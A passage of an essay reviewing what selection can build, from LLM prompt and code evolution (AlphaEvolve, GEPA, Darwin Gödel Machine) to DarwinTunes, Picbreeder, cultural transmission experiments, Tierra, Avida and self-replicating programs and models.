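Diminishing returns seem to set in early. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and tested every rewrite on 600 questions held out from selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the version they started from. Finding an improvement at those rates takes 1.4 to 4.6 bits of selection, still far less than the roughly 40 bits for AutoML-Zero's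 harder tasks, though the tasks are too different for more than a rough comparison.

Hu and Tang also found that small scoring sets exaggerate progress. When a loop selected candidates using the same 16 questions throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Selecting the highest scores favors lucky candidates as well as good ones. GEPA's validation scores overstated its gains by as much as 26 points when the validation set had 16 questions.

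### Evolved code

Code is easier to score than most text, because a computer can run it. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, used a small language model to evolve single functions of 10 to 20 lines, and needed millions of samples. One of these functions built an eight-dimensional cap set (a set of points with no three in a line) larger than any previously known.

Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), needs thousands of samples and can evolve programs hundreds of lines long. A user provides a starting program and a scoring function. AlphaEvolve draws a parent and a few other past programs from its database and shows them, with their scores, to Gemini models. The models write edits, and the system runs the edited program and stores it with its score.

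AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method of this kind, from 1969, took 49. AlphaEvolve found it indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such procedures. It started from a standard gradient-based program and mutated it 15 times in succession. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. On many of these problems, each evolved program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer that earlier programs had found.

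Like the learning programs from AutoML-Zero, these evolved programs are narrow optimizers, since each searches for answers to one kind of problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) later used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to improve bounds on how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern.

Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reduced the number of samples further. With 150 programs, it beat AlphaEvolve's result on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It saves trials by rejecting near-duplicates before running them, favoring good parents that have few offspring, and more often using whichever language model has recently produced the largest improvements. The winning program arranges the circles in a spiral, then alternates between gradient-based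 refinement and simulated annealing, a search that accepts some worse arrangements to escape dead ends. The program's novelty lies in how it combines these textbook techniques.

### How much plain sampling can do

Some of ShinkaEvolve's efficiency came from its default prompt, which includes the best known result, a suggestion to place circles at the corners, and the names of suitable software routines. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) reached the published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three after removing most of the hints.

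They also tested a baseline in which they repeatedly asked a model for programs, without evolution, and kept the best. A second method showed the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without crashing, regardless of their scores. Each method had $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. The baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second method did so on six. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In these cases, selection between rounds added little to what the model could write without it.

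How the problem was formulated often mattered more than how it was searched. For one inequality, the automated methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Such systems do not normally reformulate the problem themselves.

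One striking exception among the nine problems is finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while the two simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Still, repeated selection should help most when a long series of programs each improve on the previous one's answer, and this gap is the best sign in these experiments that selection produced something sampling would not have found.

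*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) compared a single ShinkaEvolve run of 200 programs with several shorter runs totaling 200 programs. On the task with the most numerically delicate data, one long run did about as well as ten short ones, so long lines of descent had no clear advantage there.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, evolves coding agents that modify themselves. In each round, the system draws a parent from its archive, favoring high scorers with few offspring. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement, which the parent makes to its own code. The child goes into the archive if it works well enough. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

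The public logs are evidence that the agents did not learn from their mistakes, though they appeared to. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this using the logs. Before an edit, the system usually picks at random which of the parent agent's failures to show. If the feedback guides the edit, the child should fix that failure more often than the parent's other failures. Out of 145 edits, 12 fixed the failure shown, whereas about 16 would be expected by chance. A typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

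He then simulated the run with edits that helped or hurt by amounts matching the logs but had no effect on average. The best simulated agent typically reached 51 percent, almost exactly the real system's score. Because the spread in the simulations comes from the same logs, this result shows that selection among aimless edits would be enough to produce that score, but it doesn't rule out other contributions.

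### Mutator, feedback and selection

Counting GEPA's choices gives an upper limit on how much information selection can contribute to an evolved prompt. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, where the score rose from 38 to 69 percent, GEPA requested 69 new prompts from the language model. Each decision to keep or drop a prompt carries at most 1 bit, for a total of 69 bits. The pool grows by at most one candidate per round, so the 69 choices of parent carry at most log2(69!) = 326 bits. Choosing the final winner adds about 6 more, which brings the total to at most about 401 bits. If the mutations were randomly typed text, 401 bits would be enough to determine about 84 characters, but the evolved prompt for the second search query alone has more than 2,000. The wording must therefore have come mostly from the language model and the feedback it read.

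Ablations, which remove or weaken one part of a system at a time, help to separate these two. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested a simpler kind of prompt optimizer on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. Their changes to the feedback had these effects:

- Asking the model only to rephrase the prompt, the closest test here to an aimless edit, gave no significant gain.
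- Asking it to improve the prompt, without showing it any examples, helped on two of the three tasks.
- Showing it examples with deliberately wrong answers worked about as well as showing it the right ones.
- Leaving the answers out did harm on the logic puzzles but not elsewhere.

Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to finish. The model already learned that advice in training and will produce it in response to almost any prompt to reflect.

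Feedback matters more when many failures share a cause that an edit can fix. In one of He's controlled experiments, a small Qwen model revised its own instructions after seeing a failure. It fixed a given failure 20 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing a similar one. A second small model showed a weaker effect that could have been chance. Accuracy on new questions rose mainly when the instructions contained a bad rule that He had planted. *STEVE* (2026) found that feedback on failures improved a prompt, while feedback on correct answers sharply reduced accuracy. Deployed outputs that spread are mostly successes, so someone who learns by imitating them sees mostly the less useful evidence.

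Results with weaker mutators are mixed. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the white paper, reports worse results when the system uses only small models. But larger models did not improve FunSearch, and Hu and Tang found that stronger Qwen models proposed harmful rewrites about as often as weaker ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the mutator's skill affected how many children worked at all. Agents that edited themselves produced a working agent in 49 percent of attempts, compared with 33 percent when the original agent made every edit.

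It is less clear how much the other components contribute. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that no part of its evolutionary system is enough alone. *The Little Scientist* (2026) found that a stripped-down loop beat both the paper's own elaborate procedure and versions with mutation and crossover. In He's experiments, GEPA and a simple eight-step revision loop were about equally accurate.

These results suggest that the mutator supplies most of the content. Feedback sometimes directs the mutator, and selection mainly removes the many revisions that make things worse. Removing them is essential when improvements have to accumulate, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

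### Without a scorer

An ecosystem has judges but no benchmark. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces GEPA's score with a language model that reads two sets of answers and picks the better one. In the most thorough version of the method, these verdicts also produce chess-style ratings that determine which candidates become parents. In the twelve comparisons with ordinary GEPA that used Qwen models, the version without scores did better in six, worse in five and the same in one, and its average was about half a point lower. So evolution can work without correct answers, at least when the judge is competent and sees the task.

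This is still directed selection, because the judge's criterion is always which answer is better. Liu and colleagues also use the scorer again at the end, reporting the test result of whichever candidate did best on validation tasks. People who repost a prompt apply no such consistent standard. They may like its tone, or have tried it once and got a good result by luck.

A model by Hu and Tang shows that noise of that kind can make performance decline under selection. Suppose every proposed revision lowers true accuracy by 3 points, and each measurement has a typical error of 5 points (these numbers are invented). With one proposal per round, the proposal will look like an improvement and be accepted 27 percent of the time, so accuracy will fall by an average of 0.8 points per round. If four proposals with independent errors compete, the best-looking one will be accepted 72 percent of the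 time, and the average loss will rise to 2.2 points per round. Selection can still pick out better revisions if the differences between revisions are large enough to stand out from the noise.

One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to testing selection without a scorer. It kept the same kind of mutator and feedback, but each working child replaced its parent regardless of score. After 80 rounds, the best score any agent had reached was 23 percent, up from 20 percent at the start. The only remaining filter was whether an agent worked, which was enough to keep the agents running but not to make them much better. Many deployed outputs face the same filter, since few people share a script that crashes.

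## Songs, pictures and tools shaped by many people's choices

People choose which songs, pictures and advice to pass on for reasons beyond whether they work, and those reasons differ from person to person. Two online experiments recorded what such a crowd can build. In both, a computer produced variants by blind mutation, so any lasting improvement had to come from people's choices.

### DarwinTunes

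MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, bred eight-second loops of sound. Their software, DarwinTunes, kept a population of 100 loops, each generated by its own code. Visitors to a website rated loops on a five-point scale, without seeing anyone else's ratings. Once 20 loops had ratings, the software paired off the ten most popular. It then mixed the code of each pair at random, added some mutations, and replaced all 20 rated loops with 20 new ones.

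Over 2,513 generations, the software produced 50,480 loops, and 6,931 listeners gave them 85,533 ratings. The average loop got only 1.7 ratings, so a low rating from one listener in a bad mood could end a promising lineage.

To check for progress, the team later had listeners rate 2,000 loops drawn at random from the whole run. These listeners did not know which generation a loop came from, according to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012). New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* reports that average appeal rose quickly for 500 to 600 generations and then leveled off. Two measured features, the clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythm, followed the same pattern. By generation 100, both were much higher than in a control population that bred without ratings. At 20 loops and about 34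 ratings per generation, nearly all the improvement came within about the first 12,000 of the run's 50,000 loops, after about 20,000 ratings.

The music still had room to improve. The team estimated which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity listeners would like best, and the loops had not reached it, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*. To find out why progress had stopped, MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, which splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

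Δz = cov(f, z)/F + avg(f × d)/F

Here z is a trait such as appeal, and Δz is the change in its average over one generation. The number of offspring a loop leaves is f, the average number is F, and d is how much a loop's offspring differ from it in the trait. The first term measures selection, since the covariance is positive when better loops leave more offspring. The second measures how copying changes the trait. To use invented numbers, if the ten chosen loops score 0.2 points above their batch's average and their offspring score 0.2 points below their parents, the two terms cancel and the average score stays the same.

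MacCallum and colleagues found that a decline in copying fidelity explained most of the stall. MacCallum told New Atlas that as the tunes became more complex, random mixing broke up combinations that worked. A new loop might get two basslines and no melody. Designs with many necessary parts are vulnerable to this kind of disruption, which stopped progress at a fairly low level of complexity.

DarwinTunes was partly directed, because the team decided that ratings would determine which loops bred. Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) reports that the team also fixed four beats to the bar and the Western 12-tone scale. Selection therefore did not have to discover them. But no listener was steering toward a particular style. The resulting loops were danceable electronic music, though team member Armand Leroi admitted to Scientific American that "you don't want to listen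 to them all night".

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that Kenneth Stanley's group at the University of Central Florida opened in 2007, let each user breed images in a different direction, whereas DarwinTunes pooled everyone's tastes into one population. A small neural network generated each image by computing the brightness of each point from its position. The site showed a user 15 images, the user picked one or more, and the software filled the next screen with their mutated offspring. Users could publish an image they liked, and anyone else could then branch from it, breeding it further while the original stayed available.

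*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports over 7,500 published images after three years, from over 155,000 selections. That is about 21 selections, or 310 images shown, for each one published. A session lasted about 20 generations on average, but because users built on one another's work, the average published image had 151 generations behind it. Picking the best of 15 images provides up to 2.6 bits by the formula given earlier, so those 151 generations contain at most about 390 bits of human choice. The choices did not all favor the same thing, since one user might want a face and the next a landscape. Perhaps for that reason, the number of generations behind an image was almost unrelated to its rating (correlation 0.088).

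Some of the best images surprised the people who bred them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Stanley was breeding an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like the wheels of a car. He had not been trying to make a car, and someone trying to make one would probably not have started from a face.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether aiming for a particular image would have helped to produce it. They took six images that users had evolved on Picbreeder and ran the same evolutionary software, replacing the users with a program that scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target image. They did 20 runs for each target, each with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations.

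| Target | Generations users needed | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The users who found the skull had looked at about 1,100 images (74 screens of 15), while each failed run went through 4.5 million. The runs failed because the skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a program that rewards resemblance to a skull discards such images. Users kept them because they found them attractive. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would only have made the problem worse.

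However, the comparison favors the users in one respect, because they did not set out to find that skull. The program had to produce that one image, while any of a vast number of interesting ones would have satisfied the users. Woolley and Stanley note that re-evolving the skull from scratch is virtually impossible for a person too. A capable optimizer is also a broad target, since many different designs would qualify. But people can recognize an interesting picture at every step, and it is much less clear that half-built optimizers would appeal to anyone.

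The experiment also does not show that directed search fails in general. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on targets of this kind, search that deliberately keeps a varied population does better than search aimed straight at the goal, and that gradient descent on a network with a fixed layout works well.

Picbreeder's networks also became easier to improve, which is stronger evidence in favor of undirected selection. The original crescent used 7 functions, while the re-evolved ones averaged 20 because the program had built them from small corrections. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) found that the networks users had bred tended to vary in coordinated ways, roughly as a mutation in an animal may lengthen both legs instead of one. It suggests that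 this happened because people stop branching from an image whose offspring are all dull or broken. Users therefore unintentionally selected for images that varied well, which can partly make up for blind mutation.

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of the users, which helps show how much of its success came from the users' own intelligence. The models could see images, and most of the work used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Each run had 2,000 sessions. The models' archives depicted recognizable objects nearly as well as a human archive of the same size, but by two measures they were barely more diverse than archives made by random choices. The models repeatedly branched from the same few favorites and published dozens of near-copies. Giving them 1,000 different personality descriptions brought diversity close to the human level, though 10 to 20 percent of the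 images were then noisy patterns that depicted nothing. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5. The mutation method was the same throughout, so the crowd's varied tastes seem to have been one of the main reasons for Picbreeder's success.

### Wheels that improve without understanding

Unlike songs and pictures, which only have to please people, tools have to work. Many traditional tools work well for reasons their makers cannot fully explain. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson argue that such tools result largely from cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps what the last one got right and adds small improvements.

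In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested whether this can happen without understanding. They had French university students try to make a wheel roll faster down a one-meter track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible designs. Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle let it spin up faster, and an off-center balance can give it a better start. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and all but the first in a chain saw the last two designs and times of the person before. Part of their pay depended on how well the next person did.

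The final wheels built by the first student in each chain averaged 124 meters per hour, and those built by the fifth averaged 146. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the chains, with 25 attempts each, closed roughly 70 percent of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum. Each student then had to predict which of two wheels would be faster. The first students did only slightly better than chance, and the fifth understood no more than the first, according to ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don’t understand what they are doing?* (2019).

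In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Speeds rose at about the same rate as in the chains without theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 got one that covered both causes, and 18 got one that was irrelevant. A theory about one cause made its readers better at questions on that cause but worse at questions on the second, apparently because they stopped trying designs that would have revealed the second cause.

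The experiment shows that people can improve a device without being able to explain it, but it doesn't show that they do so by making random changes. Olivier Morin, a cognitive scientist, replied in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that "learners do not tinker at random". Students mostly avoided arrangements that would slow the wheel in both ways. Derex and colleagues agree that the students' intuitions sped up the search. No single person made all 25 attempts in either version of the experiment, so it is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from passing designs on and how much came from practice.

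*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* argues that understanding matters. In 2021 François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did rise along with speed. The original finding may depend on details such as what the students saw and how the test measured understanding. In either case, 25 attempts were enough only because the people making them had some intuition about how objects move.

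### Cassava and slow feedback

Henrich's best-known historical example is cassava, a root that many people in the Amazon grow in a bitter form that releases cyanide. *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes how Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate fiber, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling the roots removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but it can leave enough cyanide to do harm over years. Someone who skipped the tedious later steps would notice nothing wrong for a long time. Henrich concludes that an individual would be unlikely to work out the full procedure, and that groups arrived at it by keeping customs that happened to protect them.

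People domesticated cassava roughly 8,000 years ago or more, or about 320 human generations. Portuguese traders took it to Africa in the 1500s without the Amazonian methods for removing its cyanide, and chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem in parts of the continent. If customs spread only from parents to children, a custom with a 10 percent advantage per generation would have become less than seven times as common relative to its rivals in the roughly 20 generations since the crop reached Africa.

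The cassava example is weaker evidence than the experiments because nobody recorded the failed attempts. Raw cassava juice makes people sick quickly, so the growers could work out part of the danger. Many African communities also developed effective soaking and fermenting methods within a few centuries, and outbreaks of poisoning often follow drought or war, when hungry people cut the process short. The case still suggests that selection can produce protections against harms no one can see, but it takes a very long time when feedback arrives years later.

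### Languages that became orderly without selection

Copying can also create order when no version leaves more copies than another. Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith showed this in 2008 with invented languages. They made up random words for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colors and three kinds of movement. A volunteer studied the words for about half of the pictures and then named all 27. The answers became the language the next volunteer studied, and so on for ten people. None of them knew they were part of a chain.

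The languages became easier to learn, partly by losing words. In one chain, a single word came to mean anything that moved sideways. In a second experiment, the researchers removed duplicate words before each lesson, so this shortcut no longer helped. Some languages then developed words with separate parts for color, shape and movement, though no volunteer had set out to design such a system. These parts let a learner correctly name a picture they had never studied.

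Ten people produced the language result, compared with the thousands of listeners behind DarwinTunes. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) cite both results in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, a reply to the DarwinTunes team, as evidence that learners' habits can produce what looks like the effect of selection. They describe the language experiments as having no selection at all. That is true of the first experiment, but in the second the researchers filtered out duplicate words, and the most language-like results depended on that filtering.

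### Selection versus attraction

The disagreement long predates DarwinTunes. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich explain culture mainly by whom and what people copy. They argue that people imitate those who are successful, or do what most others do, and that better practices spread even if each copy has errors. The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks this underrates the errors. He argues that people hardly ever copy an idea, but rebuild it from a few cues, and do so in similar ways because human minds are similar. The rebuilt versions drift toward certain forms, called attractors.

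A simple model shows how fast attraction can be. Let x be some feature of a story, a the form that people find easiest, and k the share of the remaining distance that each retelling removes:

x′ = a + (1 − k)(x − a)

If each retelling closes 30 percent of the remaining distance to a (k = 0.3), ten retellings remove 97 percent of the original distance. Selection, by comparison, needed 145 generations to bring the earlier one-in-a-million variant to half the population. Attraction works even if every version has exactly one successor, so it doesn't depend on differences in fitness. But it stops at a, which depends on what the copiers' minds already favor. So it can bring out abilities and preferences that copiers have, but it can't carry a design beyond what those support.

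The Price equation includes both selection and attraction. Selection is the first term, and attraction is part of the second, the change during copying. In DarwinTunes, copying introduced random changes that damaged the loops, so all the progress came from selection. In Kirby's first experiment, the selection term was zero, so all the progress came from changes during copying. Claidière and colleagues object that random mutation predetermined the DarwinTunes result, since real musicians change a tune on purpose when they copy it. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* similarly notes that people who copy random drum patterns soon turn them into rhythms like those found around the world. It concludes that a theory of music must account for both makers and audiences.

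In 2002 Henrich and Boyd gave what seems to me the best answer on the selection side.

They pointed out that if there are several strong attractors, retellings soon collect around each one, and a copy of a version near one attractor stays near it. The clusters then behave like faithful replicators, and even weak selection is enough to determine which one takes over. Strong attraction can thus raise copying fidelity, because a copier who knows how the thing should go repairs the errors, a kind of repair that DarwinTunes lacked. *The cultural evolution of distortion in music* combines the two ideas in the same way, with attractors that make some musical features easier to take up and social networks that determine how far each one spreads.

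Language models have strong biases of their own when they copy material. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield reported in 2023 that when ChatGPT retold stories from five earlier studies, it favored much the same content as people had: threats, bad news, social information, gender stereotypes and creatures that defy biology. Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues later had language models learn and use invented languages over successive generations. As in the human experiments, the languages gained some structure and became easier to learn, but some degenerated into vocabularies unlike any people would use. In both studies the direction of change came from the models' training, so neither is evidence that copying built a new ability.

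### Firms and religions

Music loops, pictures, wheels and cassava recipes are artifacts that may do one thing very well, as a bottle cap does, but they don't search for anything. Firms and religions are harder to classify, because they pursue goals and selection has clearly acted on them.

A firm meets a reasonable definition of an optimizer. It compares possible products, prices and suppliers by their effect on profit, and it often finds a new plan if conditions change. It can pursue profit even when most of its employees care about something else. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets would favor profitable firms even if no manager knew how to maximize profit, because unprofitable ones would run out of money.

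The selection is slow and noisy, though. About half of new American businesses close within five years. Even if quality alone decided which ones, that would be 1 bit of selection in five years. Large differences in productivity also persist among the survivors. Chad Syverson found that in a typical narrow manufacturing industry in the United States, a plant near the top makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Founders, managers and lawyers also redesign firms on purpose and copy what they think works elsewhere. They clearly had a large part in making modern firms competent, though nobody has measured how much of that competence comes from them and how much from selection.

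For religions, we have at least one good measurement of survival. Richard Sosis studied 200 nineteenth-century American communes and found that 39 percent of the religious ones still existed twenty years after their founding, compared with 6 percent of the secular ones, an advantage of about 10 percent a year. He and Eric Bressler later found that religious communes that demanded more of their members, such as giving up alcohol or possessions, tended to last longer. Members need not have adopted these rules to make the commune last. But the communes mostly died out without founding others, so this was selection by survival with little heredity, and its results had few chances to accumulate.

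Firms and religions are made up of people, who could already pursue goals. Selection favored certain ways of organizing these people, and the people did the planning. A company's charter or a religion's creed can't search for solutions unless people act on it. These examples therefore show that weakly directed selection can help assemble a larger optimizer out of smaller ones, which is much easier than building the first optimizer from parts that have no goals. A written persona that spreads among chatbot users starts with the same advantage, because the model that plays it can already plan.

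## Programs and language models that copy themselves

A computer program can contain instructions for copying itself, whereas songs, pictures and prompts need someone to copy them. If nobody scores self-copying programs, their success depends only on how many working copies they leave, so they are a good test of what undirected selection can produce.

### Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory holds only self-copying programs. The biologist Thomas Ray created it and started it with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions. This ancestor finds its own beginning and end, reserves a block of memory of that length, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and then starts the copy as a separate program (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). The memory had room for 60,000 instructions, and about 375 such programs with their unfinished copies filled it to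 the working limit.

The programs took short turns running. When memory was about 80 percent full, a routine that Ray called the reaper started deleting programs, usually the oldest first, although programs that caused errors were deleted sooner. The system also flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. So the programs varied, passed on their variations and competed for memory and computing time, without Ray scoring them.

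Parasites, which copy themselves using other programs' code, usually appeared in Tierra within the first few million instructions executed. Tierra's programs find parts of their own code by searching for short patterns. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program, so flipping one bit can change the copying routine's marker into the end marker. A program with this fault measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces an offspring of that length, with no copying routine. The offspring can still multiply by searching nearby memory for a neighbor's copying routine and running it, because Tierra lets programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it. The parasite takes less time to copy than its hosts because it is shorter.

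Other programs then evolved resistance to the parasites, and a new 51-instruction parasite overcame it. Next, "hyper-parasites" evolved that used the parasites' computing time to copy themselves, and they drove the parasites extinct. Among the survivors, a 61-instruction type evolved that could copy itself only when next to a similar program, and 27-instruction cheats soon exploited it.

Ray designed none of this, so undirected selection did build new abilities here. It could work quickly because each change was useful as soon as it appeared. But each program only repeats a fixed trick that works on a certain kind of neighbor. That makes it more like a bottle cap, which does its job without searching for a way to do it, than like an optimizer.

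The programs also stopped growing. In long runs that favored neither small nor large programs, lengths stayed near 80 instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 and stayed there. Two communities died out soon after their most common programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suspected programs of that length could no longer copy themselves accurately. At Tierra's error rates, 92 to 97 percent of copies of an 80-instruction program have no flipped bits, compared with 37 to 67 percent for a 1,000-instruction program.

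Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, found that Tierra's programs did not become more complex during a run in which they got longer. A follow-up, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, also found no sign of open-ended growth in complexity. It suggests measuring the complexity of the whole community of programs instead of individual programs, because the clearest trend on Earth in the past 540 million years has been toward more complex ecosystems, not more complex organisms.

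### Avida

Avida, a later system, gives its programs tasks. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* objects that Avida needs these tasks to keep evolution from stagnating, because its programs, unlike Tierra's, do not interact directly.

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but do nothing else. A program that computed one of nine logic functions on 32-digit binary numbers got extra computing time, so it left more copies. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two numbers and outputs 1 wherever their digits agree and 0 wherever they differ.

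The only logical operation available was NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. EQU takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions. Each population evolved for roughly 16,000 generations.

| Functions that earned computing time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
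| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations that earned time only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tested an average of 21.5 million programs, compared with 12.2 million in the populations that also earned time for simpler functions. This is the reachability problem again, since the parts of EQU earned nothing until all of them were in place. However, no particular simpler function was essential, because for each one, some populations evolved EQU without it.

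Lenski's team traced one successful lineage, which reached EQU after 111 changes to the code. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The last change before EQU destroyed the program's ability to compute NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had the resulting code. When the team reversed that change in the first program that could do EQU, the program lost that ability. So selection can sometimes get past a harmful intermediate, but only if the next mutation arrives before the line dies out.

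Lenski and colleagues chose which functions to reward and gave larger rewards for harder ones, so the selection for EQU was directed. They anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions, and reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. That is a fair answer to whether complex features can evolve at all, but among deployed outputs, a similar series of rewards would have to exist by chance.

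The rules for when a program dies can also act as a reward. *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) describes small neural networks that were placed in simulated tasks without being given a score. At each step, a network had some chance of placing a mutated copy in a neighboring cell, and it died if it failed in a way the experimenters had specified, such as letting a pole fall over. After about 300 networks, one could balance the pole indefinitely, and its copies filled every cell. In the video game Pong, where losing a point meant death, the networks found a position in which the ball bounced back and forth forever. In Space Invaders, they shot every alien but one, because the game ended when the last alien died. Survival alone was enough to produce these behaviors, but the experimenters had built in the copying and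 chosen conditions in which survival required skill.

### Copiers from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a hand-written program that copied itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with 131,072 random strings of 64 characters each. The strings were run as programs in a very simple language, in which 10 of the 256 possible characters are instructions. In each round, the computer joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and separated them again. The instructions could change either string, so one string could overwrite the other.

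Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. They took over in about 50 percent when there were no random mutations and the pairing order was fixed in advance. Only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover within 128 rounds, so copiers were seldom present at the start. When the team added a single hand-written copier, it took over within 128 rounds in 22 percent of runs, so most copiers probably fail to spread. The team concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

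*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google group, disputes that conclusion. The first study could detect copiers only once they had taken over. The follow-up introduced a test that recognizes a single copier, then counted how many programs each method had to try before finding one.

| Method | Programs tested per copier found |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
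| Random strings, all characters equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, half instructions on average | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful character made common | 94,000 |

Random sampling was much faster with the right mix of characters, which reduced the search from about 25 bits of selection to about 16.5. A good supply of variants helped more than interaction between programs did, much as a good mutator helps when prompts are evolved. Interaction was still necessary for copiers to spread, because they spread by overwriting other programs.

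How easily copiers arise also depends on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single character can copy itself, and copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier the 2024 team could write was 60 characters long. None arose in billions of executions, even in a variant where 25 characters are enough.

Once self-copying programs exist, they may improve. In simulations of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s, programs that used the chip's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory often replaced earlier copiers. The improvement was in copying, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity such systems can produce.

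### A language model that trains its offspring

These programs copy themselves by reading their own code. A language model ordinarily can't read its own weights, so it needs another way to reproduce. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, had small models write a text, called the genome, that both describes how to build an offspring and serves as its training data. A surrounding program called the box runs the cycle:

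1. The box runs the genome as a computer program, which writes a training program.
2. The training program builds a new network and trains it by gradient descent to reproduce the genome.
3. The box gives the new network the prompt "Let there be life!" and the network writes out a genome of its own, one character at a time.
4. The box runs that genome, and the cycle repeats.

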